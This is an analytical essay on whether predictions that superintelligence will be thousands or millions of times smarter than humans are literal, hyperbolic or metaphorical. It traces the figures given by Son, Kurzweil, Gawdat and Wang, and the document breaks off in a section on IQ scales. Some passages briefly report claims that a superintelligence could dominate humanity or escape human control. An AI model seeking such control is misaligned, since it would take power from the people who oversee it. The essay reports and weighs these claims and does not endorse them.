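# Superintelligence: Literal Prediction or Metaphor?

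## What is meant by superintelligence, and what would it be to take the idea literally?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical machine that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly academics and science-fiction writers. In the 2020s several companies made building ASI their stated goal, and some of their leaders began to make numerical predictions about it.

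One of the best known of these numbers is ten thousand, from Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) told shareholders that ASI would be "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans and realized in about ten years". Fortune (2026) still associated the figure with him two years later.

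The sentence is short, but it can be wrong in more than one place. It holds three claims, and a fourth often travels with them:

1. The possibility claim: a machine of this kind can exist.
2. The multiplier claim: it will be smarter than humans by a stated factor, here ten thousand.
3. The date claim: it will arrive by a stated time, here about 2034.
4. The domination claim: a superintelligence would gain control over humanity's future.

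Son's 2024 letter does not contain the domination claim. He came close to making it when he met the South Korean president in December 2025. RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* reported that he compared the future relationship between ASI and people to that between people and their pets.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, a machine might beat every human at everything, but only in 2090 and by a margin that nobody can express as a number. The possibility claim would then be true, the date claim false, and the multiplier claim either false or meaningless. The date and multiplier claims do depend on the possibility claim, because if a superintelligence cannot exist, it will not arrive by 2034 or surpass anyone by any factor. The domination claim is about what a superintelligence would do if there were one, so it could be true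 even if nobody ever builds one.

The multiplier claim also needs a baseline, and Son's sentence doesn't specify which humans he means. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, took the baseline to be the most intelligent person on the planet. According to SoftBank (2024), Junichi Miyakawa, who runs the group's telecoms company, took it to be humankind. If Miyakawa meant everyone's intelligence added together, his baseline includes some eight billion people rather than one. On another occasion, which Financial News' *Masayoshi Son* (2025) covered, Son defined ASI as intelligence 10,000 times greater than the human brain. Under that definition the multiplier claim cannot be false, but the possibility claim becomes much harder to satisfy, since a machine only a hundred times smarter than people would not count.

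### Definitions of superintelligence and AGI

Older definitions of superintelligence contain no number. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the passage that the e-book service Bookmate reproduces, Good defined it as a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. A chess program does not meet this definition, however well it plays, because the machine has to outdo the cleverest person, rather than the average one, at all intellectual work.

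Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also gave the idea a popular name, "singularity", which compares this moment to the edge of a black hole, where the old rules stop applying. His category was wider than Good's because it included people so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman, and people with biologically improved intellects.

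The definition at the start of this section follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide readership. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, highlights Bostrom's point, borrowed from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. The comparison does not quantify either gap.

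Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, thinks as a human does, but much faster. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers that draws on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a program as able as Einstein that makes one revolutionary discovery every five years. If its owners moved it to a computer two hundred times faster, it would have exactly the same thoughts but make a discovery roughly every nine days.

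A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, described something like this in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, where he spoke of a cluster of AIs that would be smarter than all of humanity combined. The ASI in Son's 2024 letter also fits, because it grows out of a network of AI models that stimulate one another.

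A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking, in roughly the way that humans think better than chimpanzees, not just faster. A multiplier such as "two hundred times" has a plain meaning when applied to speed, and one can count the members of a collective, but quality has no agreed unit.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, because an AGI only has to match humans across most cognitive tasks. An essay in The Conversation describes a grid by the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google that helps distinguish the two. The grid has six levels of performance, from "no AI" to "superhuman", and separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A superintelligence would have to be both superhuman and general, while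 AGI is general but at a lower level of performance.

Speakers do not reliably keep to this distinction. CNN (2023) reported that in October 2023 Son expected AGI to be ten times more intelligent than the sum of all human intelligence. By June 2024 he wrote that AGI would only be as great as a human genius. What he called AGI in 2023 would be a superintelligence under any of the definitions above, so a date for "AGI" means little unless we know which of the two the speaker meant.

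### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the expectation that AGI would lead to superintelligence rests on an argument by Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity is also better at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, and that machine can do the same. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and Good called the rapid growth he expected from it an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Son puts the argument more bluntly in Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner*, explaining that one model generates the next, which ends up "exponentially smarter than all of us".

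Bostrom put the argument into a simple formula. If I is the intelligence of the system, O the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") and R the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"), then

dI/dt = O / R.

While human engineers supply the effort, O depends on budgets and staff. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so O rises along with I. If R stays constant, I then grows exponentially. If R rises in step with I, the two effects cancel out and I grows at a steady rate. How R would change is an open question, and the formula doesn't specify it.

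### Four ways to read a sentence about the future

People can interpret the claim that machines will be ten thousand times smarter than humans in at least four ways: as a literal forecast, hyperbole, a metaphor, or part of a model or analogy. Different evidence counts against each interpretation.

A reader can take a forecast literally without believing it. A literal forecast says that the described thing will happen, so events can show it true or false. For example, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. *I. J. Good*, on the website Boys Who Cried AI, lists this as a closed prediction because the century ended without such a machine. Good gave only better-than-even odds, though, and a single miss does not prove those odds wrong. Vinge's thirty-year forecast also expired unfulfilled in 2023. Neither failure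 affects the claim that such a machine is possible.

Some literal forecasts are so vague that they are hard to prove wrong. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. The Conversation's essay converts this into about a decade, but the phrase could cover anything from two thousand days, or five and a half years, to nine thousand, or almost twenty-five years. Because Altman said "might", the forecast could be defended even if superintelligence had not arrived by then.

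Hyperbole is deliberate exaggeration on a real scale, where the speaker means the direction but not the figure. In October 2026 the host of a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone reminded Son of his prediction that AI would be 10,000 times smarter within ten years. Son answered, in the Chinese translation printed in 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, that however one defines it, an AI a thousand times smarter would without doubt be very intelligent and begin to innovate. His figure was now ten times smaller, which would need explaining if it were meant literally, but neither of them remarks on the change in the published exchange.

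If the 10,000 is hyperbole, a machine that turns out to be 300 times smarter than humans does not refute the claim. The claim would be wrong only if its direction were wrong, for example if machines stalled at or below the human level. If the speaker goes on to calculate with the figure, that is evidence that it is not hyperbole. Son may be doing this in his 2024 letter when he suggests that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level, or he may be repeating the hyperbole.

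A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. Son (2026), in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, compares SoftBank to a goose that lays golden eggs and explains that each egg stands for ¥1 trillion of net asset value, so the company had three eggs in 2010 and 74 in 2026. A collapse in the value of SoftBank's holdings would count against this comparison, but the literal differences between a company and a goose do not. So a metaphor can have content that is easy to check once the listener knows what it stands for.

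On a metaphorical reading, talk of superintelligence is really about something else, perhaps a company, a market or a religious hope. I. J. Good expressed a little of that religious hope when he wrote that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image". If a speaker acts in ways that make sense only if he expects an actual machine, that is evidence against reading him metaphorically.

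People use models and analogies to reach conclusions, which can be entirely literal even when the model or analogy is not meant to describe the future. In a passage that Afflictor reprints, Vinge called the evolutionary past the best analogy he could see. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can adapt far more quickly by representing the world in their heads and trying things out there. He inferred that greater-than-human minds would speed progress up again. The *Superintelligence FAQ* argues from a made-up IQ scale on which rats score 10 and Einstein 200, but it warns in capitals that this is not how IQ works, so the objection that rats have no IQ does not count against its argument.

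A faulty inference from a model to the world does count against the model. The same FAQ imagines an AI that makes a breakthrough in AI design every nine days and becomes 10% faster with each one. By the end of March it is making one every second. The arithmetic is correct, because if each wait is a tenth shorter than the last, the waits total at most 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days. But if each breakthrough is also harder than the last by the same proportion, the wait stays at nine days and there is no intelligence explosion.

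Several of the objections that Brundage collects against Bostrom are of this type. Katja Grace, a researcher who worked through the book, found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when they get more funding, which weakens the link between effort and growth in Bostrom's formula. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, doubted that much more computing power and knowledge must bring much more intelligence. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. The FAQ argues the other way, citing the tendency of brain size and intelligence to go together across species. Both sides are arguing about whether the comparison holds, which they can do without waiting for a predicted date to pass.

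A single sentence can call for more than one of these readings. Son's 2024 sentence may well be literal about when superintelligence will arrive but hyperbolic about how intelligent it will be. He seems to treat the date as a forecast to be revised in light of news. Asianet Newsable reported that in June 2026 he shortened the ten years to about two, pointing to AI models that design their successors. He has not revised the figure of ten thousand in this way, and the podcast answer suggests that he holds it loosely.

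His remarks in Seoul in December 2025 are more mixed still. "We will become fish" is a figure of speech, and nobody expects gills. When the president asked whether ASI could win the Nobel Prize in Literature, Son replied that he thought it would, which is a plain forecast that the Swedish Academy could one day settle. The comparison with pets is figurative on its surface, yet pets live at their owners' discretion, so it carries something close to the domination claim in literal earnest, if in a friendly tone. (In his 2026 letter ASI is "a tool, a colleague, and a partner". Nobody is the pet of a tool.)

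It is harder to tell whether the number is meant literally. Son told the president that the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's is 10,000 times, and that ASI would be 10,000 times smarter than people. If the goldfish comparison is only an illustration, it doesn't support the figure. If it is a measurement, a human brain must have 10,000 times as much of some quantity as a goldfish's, and there must be some reason to think that intelligence grows in proportion to that quantity.

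## Who says machines will be thousands or millions of times smarter, and where do the numbers come from?

Some claims about how many times smarter machines will be start from a countable quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip, while others have no stated basis. The best-known claims come from four men. Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized Vinge's term. Mo Gawdat was chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, and now writes about AI. Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer. Masayoshi Son has made more of these claims than the other three combined.

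| Date | Speaker | Claim | Audience | What he counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Kurzweil | A billion times all human intelligence, by 2045 | Readers of his book | Calculations per second |
| February and October 2017 | Son | An IQ of 10,000 against a human 100, in about 30 years | Telecoms executives in Barcelona, investors in Riyadh | Transistors on a chip |
| About 2021 | Gawdat | A billion times, by 2049 | Readers of his book | Yearly doublings of the "power" of AI |
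| 2022 | Kurzweil | "Many millions fold", by 2045 | Podcast listeners | Computation per dollar |
| October 2023 | Son | Ten times all of humanity, by 2030 or within ten years | SoftBank's corporate conference | Nothing stated |
| By 2024 | Gawdat | An IQ of 1,500 or more, within a few years | Executives at the Nordic Business Forum | Tenfold steps between versions of GPT |
| June 2024 | Son | 10,000 times, in about ten years | Shareholders | Nothing stated |
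| December 2025 | Son | 10,000 times | The South Korean president | The gap between a goldfish's brain and a person's |
| June 2026 | Son | 10,000 times, as the definition of ASI | Shareholders | Nothing stated |
| July 2026 | Son | No factor, but 100 trillion AI agents by 2040 | SoftBank's corporate conference | Agents |
| October 2026 | Son | 1,000 times | Podcast listeners | Nothing stated |
| November 2026 | Wang | 1,000 times | His followers on X | Nothing stated |

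A small factor can be a big claim because the baselines differ. If the intelligence of eight billion people simply adds up, then ten times all of humanity, which looks like the most modest entry in the table, is 80 billion times one person. That is eight million times the figure Son gave his shareholders eight months later.

### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's billion has the most complete derivation of any figure in the table. In *The Singularity Is Near* he reasons roughly as follows:

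1. A computer needs about 10^16 calculations per second to do what one human brain does. Kurzweil got this estimate by scaling up from parts of the nervous system that researchers had already imitated in software, such as the retina, and then rounding up to be cautious.
2. There are about 10^10 people (again rounding up), so all human brains together do about 10^26 calculations per second.
3. The price of computing has fallen exponentially for a century. If it goes on falling, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s.
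4. By then the world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing, which is 10^9 lots of $1,000. It will therefore add about 10^35 calculations per second each year.
5. 10^35 / 10^26 = 10^9, or a billion.

Kurzweil's billion is the ratio of the computing power of all the hardware the world would buy in one year to that of all human brains in 2005. Comparing one machine with one person would give an even larger number, since a $1,000 computer of the mid-2040s would have 10^26 / 10^16, or ten billion, times the computing power of a single brain. The result also depends on the estimate for the brain. If a brain does a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil assumed, the billion falls to a million.

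Seventeen years later Kurzweil gave a smaller and vaguer figure. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that by 2045 "we'll be able to multiply our intelligence many millions fold". He and the host were looking at a chart of how much computation a dollar bought each year from 1939 to 2021, adjusted for inflation. The vertical axis was logarithmic, so the nearly straight line meant exponential growth. Kurzweil pointed out that this growth had continued through a world war, several recessions, and the shifts from relays to vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He added that better software multiplies the gains from better hardware.

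Kurzweil did not work out the "many millions" on air, but the figure is modest by the standards of his own charts. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576), so reaching the first million between 2022 and 2045 takes one doubling about every fourteen months. A second chart in the interview showed that the computation used to train AI models had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, it would double 46 times by 2045, growing by a factor of about 70 trillion. Kurzweil didn't claim anything like that, and he noted that this curve rises partly because companies are spending more money on each model.

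The charts measure computation, but the claim is about intelligence. Kurzweil connects the two by treating intelligence as something that grows with the number of parts. On the podcast he said that the human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain where he locates thinking, has 300 million modules, and that people could multiply this by ten, a hundred, a thousand or a million. In that conversation, he did not discuss whether a mind with a million times as many modules would be a million times smarter. He said that asking what the extra modules would be for was like asking about the value of music if you had never heard any.

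Kurzweil means the "our" in "our intelligence" literally. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, probably with tiny robots that carry signals between the neocortex and the cloud. He sees this as a continuation of the smartphone, which he says already makes him much smarter. When the host described a technology that goes beyond human capabilities, Kurzweil answered that "we ride along". The million-fold gap is therefore between people in 2045 and people today.

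Kurzweil's number is a forecast of how much intelligence will grow, not of machines dominating people. He also expects people to gain the machines' abilities, so citing the number as a forecast that machines will far surpass humanity leaves out half of his prediction. He does think it "might be a negative scenario" if AI overcomes its main problems before people have enhanced themselves.

### Transistors and neurons

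Son's best-documented derivation is older than his claim that ASI will be ten thousand times smarter than people. A set of slides by SoftBank (2015) begins with a bell curve of IQ scores, on which the average person has 100, Albert Einstein 190 and Leonardo da Vinci 205, although Leonardo died almost four centuries before anyone devised an IQ test. The next slide extends the scale to show artificial intelligence with an IQ of 10,000 at one end and the whole human range at the other.

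The slides then turn to chips. A chip had 3 billion transistors in 2010. SoftBank expected the number to pass 30 billion, which it took to be the number of cells in a human brain, in 2018, and to reach 3 quadrillion in 2040. These figures imply three quite different multipliers:

- The chip of 2040 has a million times as many transistors as the chip of 2010.
- The chip of 2040 has 100,000 times as many transistors as a brain has cells, on SoftBank's count.
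- The AI has 100 times the IQ of an average person.

The slides contain no formula for converting transistor counts into IQ. If IQ rose in proportion to the number of components, a chip with 100,000 times as many components as a brain would have an IQ of 100 × 100,000, or ten million. The IQ figure of 10,000 looks like a round number someone picked because it was impressively far beyond the usual range, although SoftBank may have had a calculation that it didn't show.

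The growth curve is also uneven. A million-fold increase in thirty years means doubling every 18 months, the rate in a common version of Moore's law, which is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. But going from 3 billion to 30 billion in eight years means doubling only every 29 months. The count would then have to double about every 16 months from 2018 onwards to reach 3 quadrillion on time.

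Son made the argument in February 2017 at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, the telecoms industry's main trade show. Fanatical Futurist (2017) quotes him predicting a million times more transistors on a chip within thirty years, and saying that "if you have a million times more binary systems", he thinks they will be smarter than us. This is more cautious than the headlines it produced. The million-fold figure applies only to the transistors, and Son offers it as his opinion that the chips will be smarter, without saying by how much.

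The IQ figure came in the same speech, but journalists reported it differently. Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017), which carried a Reuters report, and Total Telecom's *MWC 2017 Masayoshi Son is smart but machines will soon be smarter* (2017) both gave an IQ of 10,000, against 100 for the average human. Architosh's *ARM says brain cells in chips will surpass neurons in humans* (2017) gave the same ratio, reporting that the chips in a pair of tennis shoes might have 100 times the IQ of the average human brain. But Aaron Pressman, who covered the speech separately for Fortune, reported an IQ "equal to 1,000 times the average human", which would be a score of 100,000.

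SoftBank's 2015 slides support the lower figure, since they show 100 and 10,000 side by side. Total Telecom reported that in thirty years a processor would have thirty times more transistors than a brain has neurons, but that matches neither the slides nor the million that Son mentioned on stage. The reporter may have confused the number of years with the factor.

Son repeated his prediction of an IQ of 10,000 that October at an investment conference in Riyadh, according to IBTimes UK's *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity', create AI with IQ of 10,000*. Yicai Global's *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years* quotes him reassuring his listeners that even in thirty years "at least some humans will have a better imagination" than the machines. If he meant that, a machine with an IQ of 10,000 would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because the best humans would still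 have more imagination, which is an important domain.

In 2017, Son's figure of ten thousand was a score, equal to a hundred times the human average. By 2024 he was using it as a multiplier, which made the claim a hundred times larger, and he had shortened the predicted wait from thirty years to ten. None of the reports of the later speeches mentions the change. Son may have found a new basis for the figure, perhaps the goldfish comparison he used in Seoul, or he may have remembered the number but forgotten that it was a score.

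The slides date from November 2015, before Son bought the British chip designer Arm for $32 billion in 2016, so the purchase was not his reason for choosing transistors. He told the Barcelona audience that this vision was why he bought Arm.

### Repeated doubling

A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. Gawdat's forecasts rely on this. The interviewer opens his Thought Economics interview by stating that AI will be a billion times more intelligent than humans by 2049. Gawdat makes this claim in his book *Scary Smart* (2021), but he gives no such figure in his interview answers. The billion figure also circulates with the date 2045. In the interview, he asks the reader to wait ten years, double the power of AI, and then "double it again every year".

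If we start counting in 2021, the thirtieth doubling falls in 2051, which is close enough to 2049. But this only works if machines were already as intelligent as people in 2021, since the billion is a multiple of human intelligence. Suppose they reach human level in 2029, when Kurzweil expects a computer to pass a demanding Turing test, in which it must convince a sophisticated judge over several hours that it is human. That leaves twenty years for thirty doublings, so machine intelligence has to double every eight months instead of every twelve.

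Gawdat also doesn't make clear what is doubling. He speaks of the "power" of AI, and earlier in the interview he says that "We don't really know what intelligence is", only how it manifests. The admission is reasonable, but it means his figure of a billion has no unit of measurement.

The interview's one genuine factor of about a billion comes from an experiment Gawdat describes, in which Google's quantum computer Sycamore took 200 seconds to solve a problem that would have taken the fastest ordinary computer around 10,000 years. Ten thousand years is about 3.2 × 10^11 seconds, so on these figures Sycamore was roughly 1.6 billion times faster. The speed-up was on one problem, and a quantum computer has no such advantage on most others. Gawdat uses it to suggest that an AI running on a quantum computer might learn in a microsecond what now takes months.

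Elsewhere in the conversation, Gawdat says that if people are 100% smarter than the great apes, they are still at 1% of the intelligence of the machines. Taken literally, this makes a person twice as smart as an ape and a machine a hundred times as smart as a person. A hundred is ten million times less than a billion. Gawdat is obviously not calculating here, and he could have made the same point with almost any large number.

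He used tenfold steps, rather than doublings, in a talk at the Nordic Business Forum. According to Solis, a technology analyst who watched the talk, he said GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had an estimated IQ of about 155, the low end of the 155 to 180 that people attribute to Elon Musk. GPT-4 performed roughly ten times better than the version before it, and the argument was that another tenfold improvement in the next version could give us an AI with an IQ of 1,500 or more within a few years. The version of this argument that ends at 1,600 starts from 160, a score that people often give Einstein.

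Gawdat's multiplication is correct, but he applies a factor from one scale to a number from another. If each version has ten times the IQ of the one before, and GPT-4 has an IQ of 155, then its predecessor had an IQ of about 15. A person with that score could not hold a conversation, yet the predecessor was the model that made ChatGPT famous, so IQ can't be what improved tenfold. Two more tenfold increases would also give an IQ of 15,500, which means two new releases would be enough to overtake the machine that Son expected in thirty years.

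### Clock speed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a factor of ten million that looks like a multiplier claim and isn't one. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second (200 Hz), while an ordinary processor of the time went through about two billion cycles per second (2 GHz). Dividing the second figure by the first gives

2,000,000,000 / 200 = 10,000,000.

Signals also travel faster in a machine. Nerve fibres carry them at up to about 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times as fast.

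Bostrom offers these ratios as reasons to think that hardware could far outperform the human brain. He doesn't conclude that a machine would be ten million times smarter, or even that it would think ten million times faster. One processor cycle does much less than a thought, and a brain makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once.

The multiplier depends on what one decides to count. Kurzweil estimates that a brain does 10^16 calculations per second. At that rate, a single 2 GHz processor that does one calculation per cycle would need five million seconds, or about 58 days, to do one second of the brain's work. The same chip is five million times slower than a brain by Kurzweil's count and ten million times faster by Bostrom's ratio. The "five million times slower" figure is a poor guide to what AI can do, because real processors do more than one calculation per cycle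 and data centres have a great many of them.

Bostrom also imagines a copy of a human mind that runs ten thousand times faster than the original, and works out that it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Son's ten thousand would have a clear meaning if it referred to speed in this way, but his explanations are about transistors, goldfish and AI models that stimulate one another.

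### Numbers without a derivation

Most of the recent figures have no published calculation behind them. In 2023, Son said that AGI would be ten times more intelligent than all of humanity. The argument that CNN and others reported was that AI had begun to learn, train and draw inferences by itself, "just like human beings". This may be a reason to think that machines can overtake people, but it doesn't support a factor of ten over a factor of two or a thousand.

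Son only partly explained his 2024 figure. According to PYMNTS's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son*, he told shareholders that AGI would be one to ten times smarter than humans and would arrive within three to five years. Superintelligent models would then interact with one another and become ten thousand times smarter than humans. Even starting from the upper end, the interaction has to contribute a factor of a thousand. Son did not say that he was adding up the abilities of a thousand models, each ten times smarter than a person, and abilities do not simply add up in committees of people.

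Verdict also quotes his reason for caring about the difference. If AI is not massively smarter than humans, he said, "we don't need to change the way of living", but ASI would be a "totally different story". On this account, ten stands for a future in which people get a very good tool and carry on as before, and ten thousand for one in which they can't. Any sufficiently large number would serve the second purpose, so ten thousand doesn't need a derivation.

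AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026) covered the shareholders' meeting of June 2026, where Son again defined ASI as AI ten thousand times smarter than a human and again did not explain how he derived the figure. Three weeks later, at the SoftBank World conference in Tokyo, he forecast a number of AI agents instead of a multiple of human intelligence. Moise (2026), in *„Era oamenilor” se apropie de sfârșit*, reported that he expects 100 trillion agents by 2040, meaning programs that make their own decisions, act on them and communicate with other agents. *SoftBank Ramal 100 Triliun Agen AI dan 1 Miliar Robot Humanoid* (2026), a report in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, adds that Son expects them to copy themselves and help develop further agents.

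A count is better than a multiplier in one respect, because somebody could check it in 2040 if people agree by then on what counts as one agent. Son's method is still unclear. The 2015 slides put the world population in 2040 at ten billion, which would make 100 trillion agents exactly ten thousand per person. That may be where the 100 trillion comes from, or it may be a coincidence, since both are round numbers.

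Something similar happened to the robots. SoftBank's slides forecast ten billion "smart robots" by 2040, one for every human being, and Son was still using the figure in Barcelona in 2017. In July 2026, as 장 (2026), in *손정의 “인간이 정점인 시대는 끝난다*, reported, he expected one billion humanoid robots by the same year. Each would do the work of ten people, so together they would amount to ten billion workers. The number of machines had fallen by a factor of ten, and the total was still ten billion. ("Smart robots" may have been a wider category than humanoids, in which case the two forecasts are compatible.)

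Wang's figure of a thousand has the least support. On 22 November 2026 he posted a long essay on X, after a mathematician used an AI model to help produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. TheWrap quotes the essay, in which Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, explains Wang's reasoning in more detail. He thinks AI models no longer lack raw intelligence, but are still held back by a lack of know-how in particular fields, by "plumbing" and by the need to run experiments. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) also reports his argument that AI research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so AI will soon be able to automate its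 own improvement.

If all of this is right, machines will greatly surpass people, but none of it implies a factor of a thousand rather than five or a million. Wang asks the reader to suppose a machine a thousand times smarter and describes what would be difficult about living with it, but he doesn't forecast one. His sentence would be just as true if the factor never exceeded fifty, so it is odd to list him alongside Kurzweil as someone who has predicted a number, though headlines tend to treat any sentence with a large number in it as a prediction.

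### Promises, prophecies and goldfish

The same speakers present their numbers differently depending on the audience. Son presents superintelligence to investors as a promise. In a presentation by SoftBank (2016), a slide with the words "Birth of Super-intelligence" introduces a list of benefits, in which people can predict the future, live for more than a hundred years, and have no more car accidents. The report by SoftBank (2023) charts the speed of evolution from the emergence of humans through the agricultural and industrial revolutions to the present and beyond. The company labelled the axis "illustrative", a caveat missing from the speeches. In that year's message to investors, *CEO Message*, Son (2023) described his ambition as being "an architect in support of the future of humanity", which presents the arrival of superintelligence as something that SoftBank helps to design.

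Other statements are closer to prophecy, in that the speaker announces a future that people cannot influence. Kurzweil has kept to 2045 since 2005 and says that nobody can imagine what follows. Gawdat told Thought Economics that he had once upset people by saying that "in creating AI, we were creating a God", and he stood by it, arguing that a superintelligence could perform godlike feats. In July 2026, Son said that the era in which humans are the highest form of life on Earth would end. According to wallstreet-online's *SoftBank-Chef Son* (2026), he added that this would happen "for better or worse" and that nobody could stop it.

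Comparisons with animals are common, and the same animal can be used to make different points. A magazine profile excerpted on Zinio, a digital newsstand, describes Son as known for his "fanciful analogies". In October 2023 he asked the business audience at SoftBank World whether they wanted to be a goldfish. *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reports his point as being that people who avoided AI would become like apes next to the people who used it. He was comparing two groups of humans, and anyone could join the second by adopting the technology. When he used the goldfish again in Seoul two years later, it stood for everybody, whether or not they adopted AI.

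In *Scary Smart*, Gawdat compares a person next to the AI of 2049 to a fly next to Einstein. He told Thought Economics that people could become irrelevant to the destiny of the planet, much as apes are now, and that a machine looking for a biological partner might well choose the ape, which is physically superior. Kurzweil's phrase "we ride along" doesn't compare people to animals, which fits his view that humans will be part of the superintelligence.

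The same number can appear in a hopeful message or an alarming one. In October 2026, on the Blackstone podcast, Son used a machine a thousand times smarter than people as an example of something that would certainly innovate, which he regards as good news. The following month, Wang used such a machine as an example of something that humanity could hardly hope to control. Neither of them had derived the thousandfold figure.

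Son has drawn both worrying and hopeful conclusions from his own number. In Barcelona in 2017 he joked that "We will be less than our shoes", and Pressman noted in Fortune that the audience laughed. When asked about danger, he said AI would be a partner if people used it well and a risk if they misused it. Total Telecom reported that he cited an Oxford University list of twelve risks to civilisation, which included AI, and suggested that AI could solve the other eleven.

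By 4 October 2026, Son's tone had changed. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be*, reported that he told an audience in Kyoto that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous", and that countries would have to build trust to control the threat. Bloomberg, whose report she drew on, considered the remark uncharacteristic. His reasoning was still much the same as in 2017, since in both speeches the danger comes from people who misuse the machine and his remedy is for people to behave better.

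Wang worries about the machine itself, or at least about what happens when it improves without limits. In his post, he warns against a "handover" of society to AI. In a follow-up the next day, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership matters more than ever. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reported that Musk had meanwhile called the arrival of superintelligence "unequivocal", without saying how many times smarter than humans it is.

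## Can one mind be a million times smarter than another?

The claim that machines will be a million times smarter than people can only be literally true if intelligence is more like weight than like a date. One suitcase can weigh twice as much as another, but the year 2000 was not twice as late as the year 1000, because calendars count from an arbitrary starting point. In the Hebrew calendar, the same two years are roughly 5760 and 4760.

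### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from a Harvard psychologist. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how much one can change their numbers before they stop doing their job. Three of his types matter here:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. Geologists rank minerals by hardness, with talc at 1 and diamond at 10. They could renumber diamond as 50 and the scale would work as well as before.
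- An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since in Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50.
- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Lengths, durations and counts are examples. Converting inches to centimetres multiplies every length by the same number, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

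According to Stevens, if we can add a constant to every number on a scale without losing anything, it isn't a ratio scale, and "twice as much" has no meaning on it.

Statisticians have argued about this classification for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to designers of statistical software using it as a guide. But one can reject Stevens's rules about statistical methods and still accept that ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales illustrate.

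### What an IQ score measures

IQ fails Stevens's test because of how psychologists construct it:

1. They give the test to a large sample of people. For the third edition of the most widely used test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, this was 2,450 Americans.
2. They put the results in order.
3. They convert each position in that order into a number on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. (The standard deviation measures spread. About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.)

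An IQ score is a way of stating a person's rank among other people, so someone who does better than 84% of people gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% gets 130.

The mean IQ of 100 is a convention. If psychologists had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the people who now score 140 and 70 would score about 767 and 300. The first score would be 2.6 times the second instead of twice as large, although neither person had changed. RIOT IQ (2025), a test publisher's website, warns that a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as a person with an IQ of 70.

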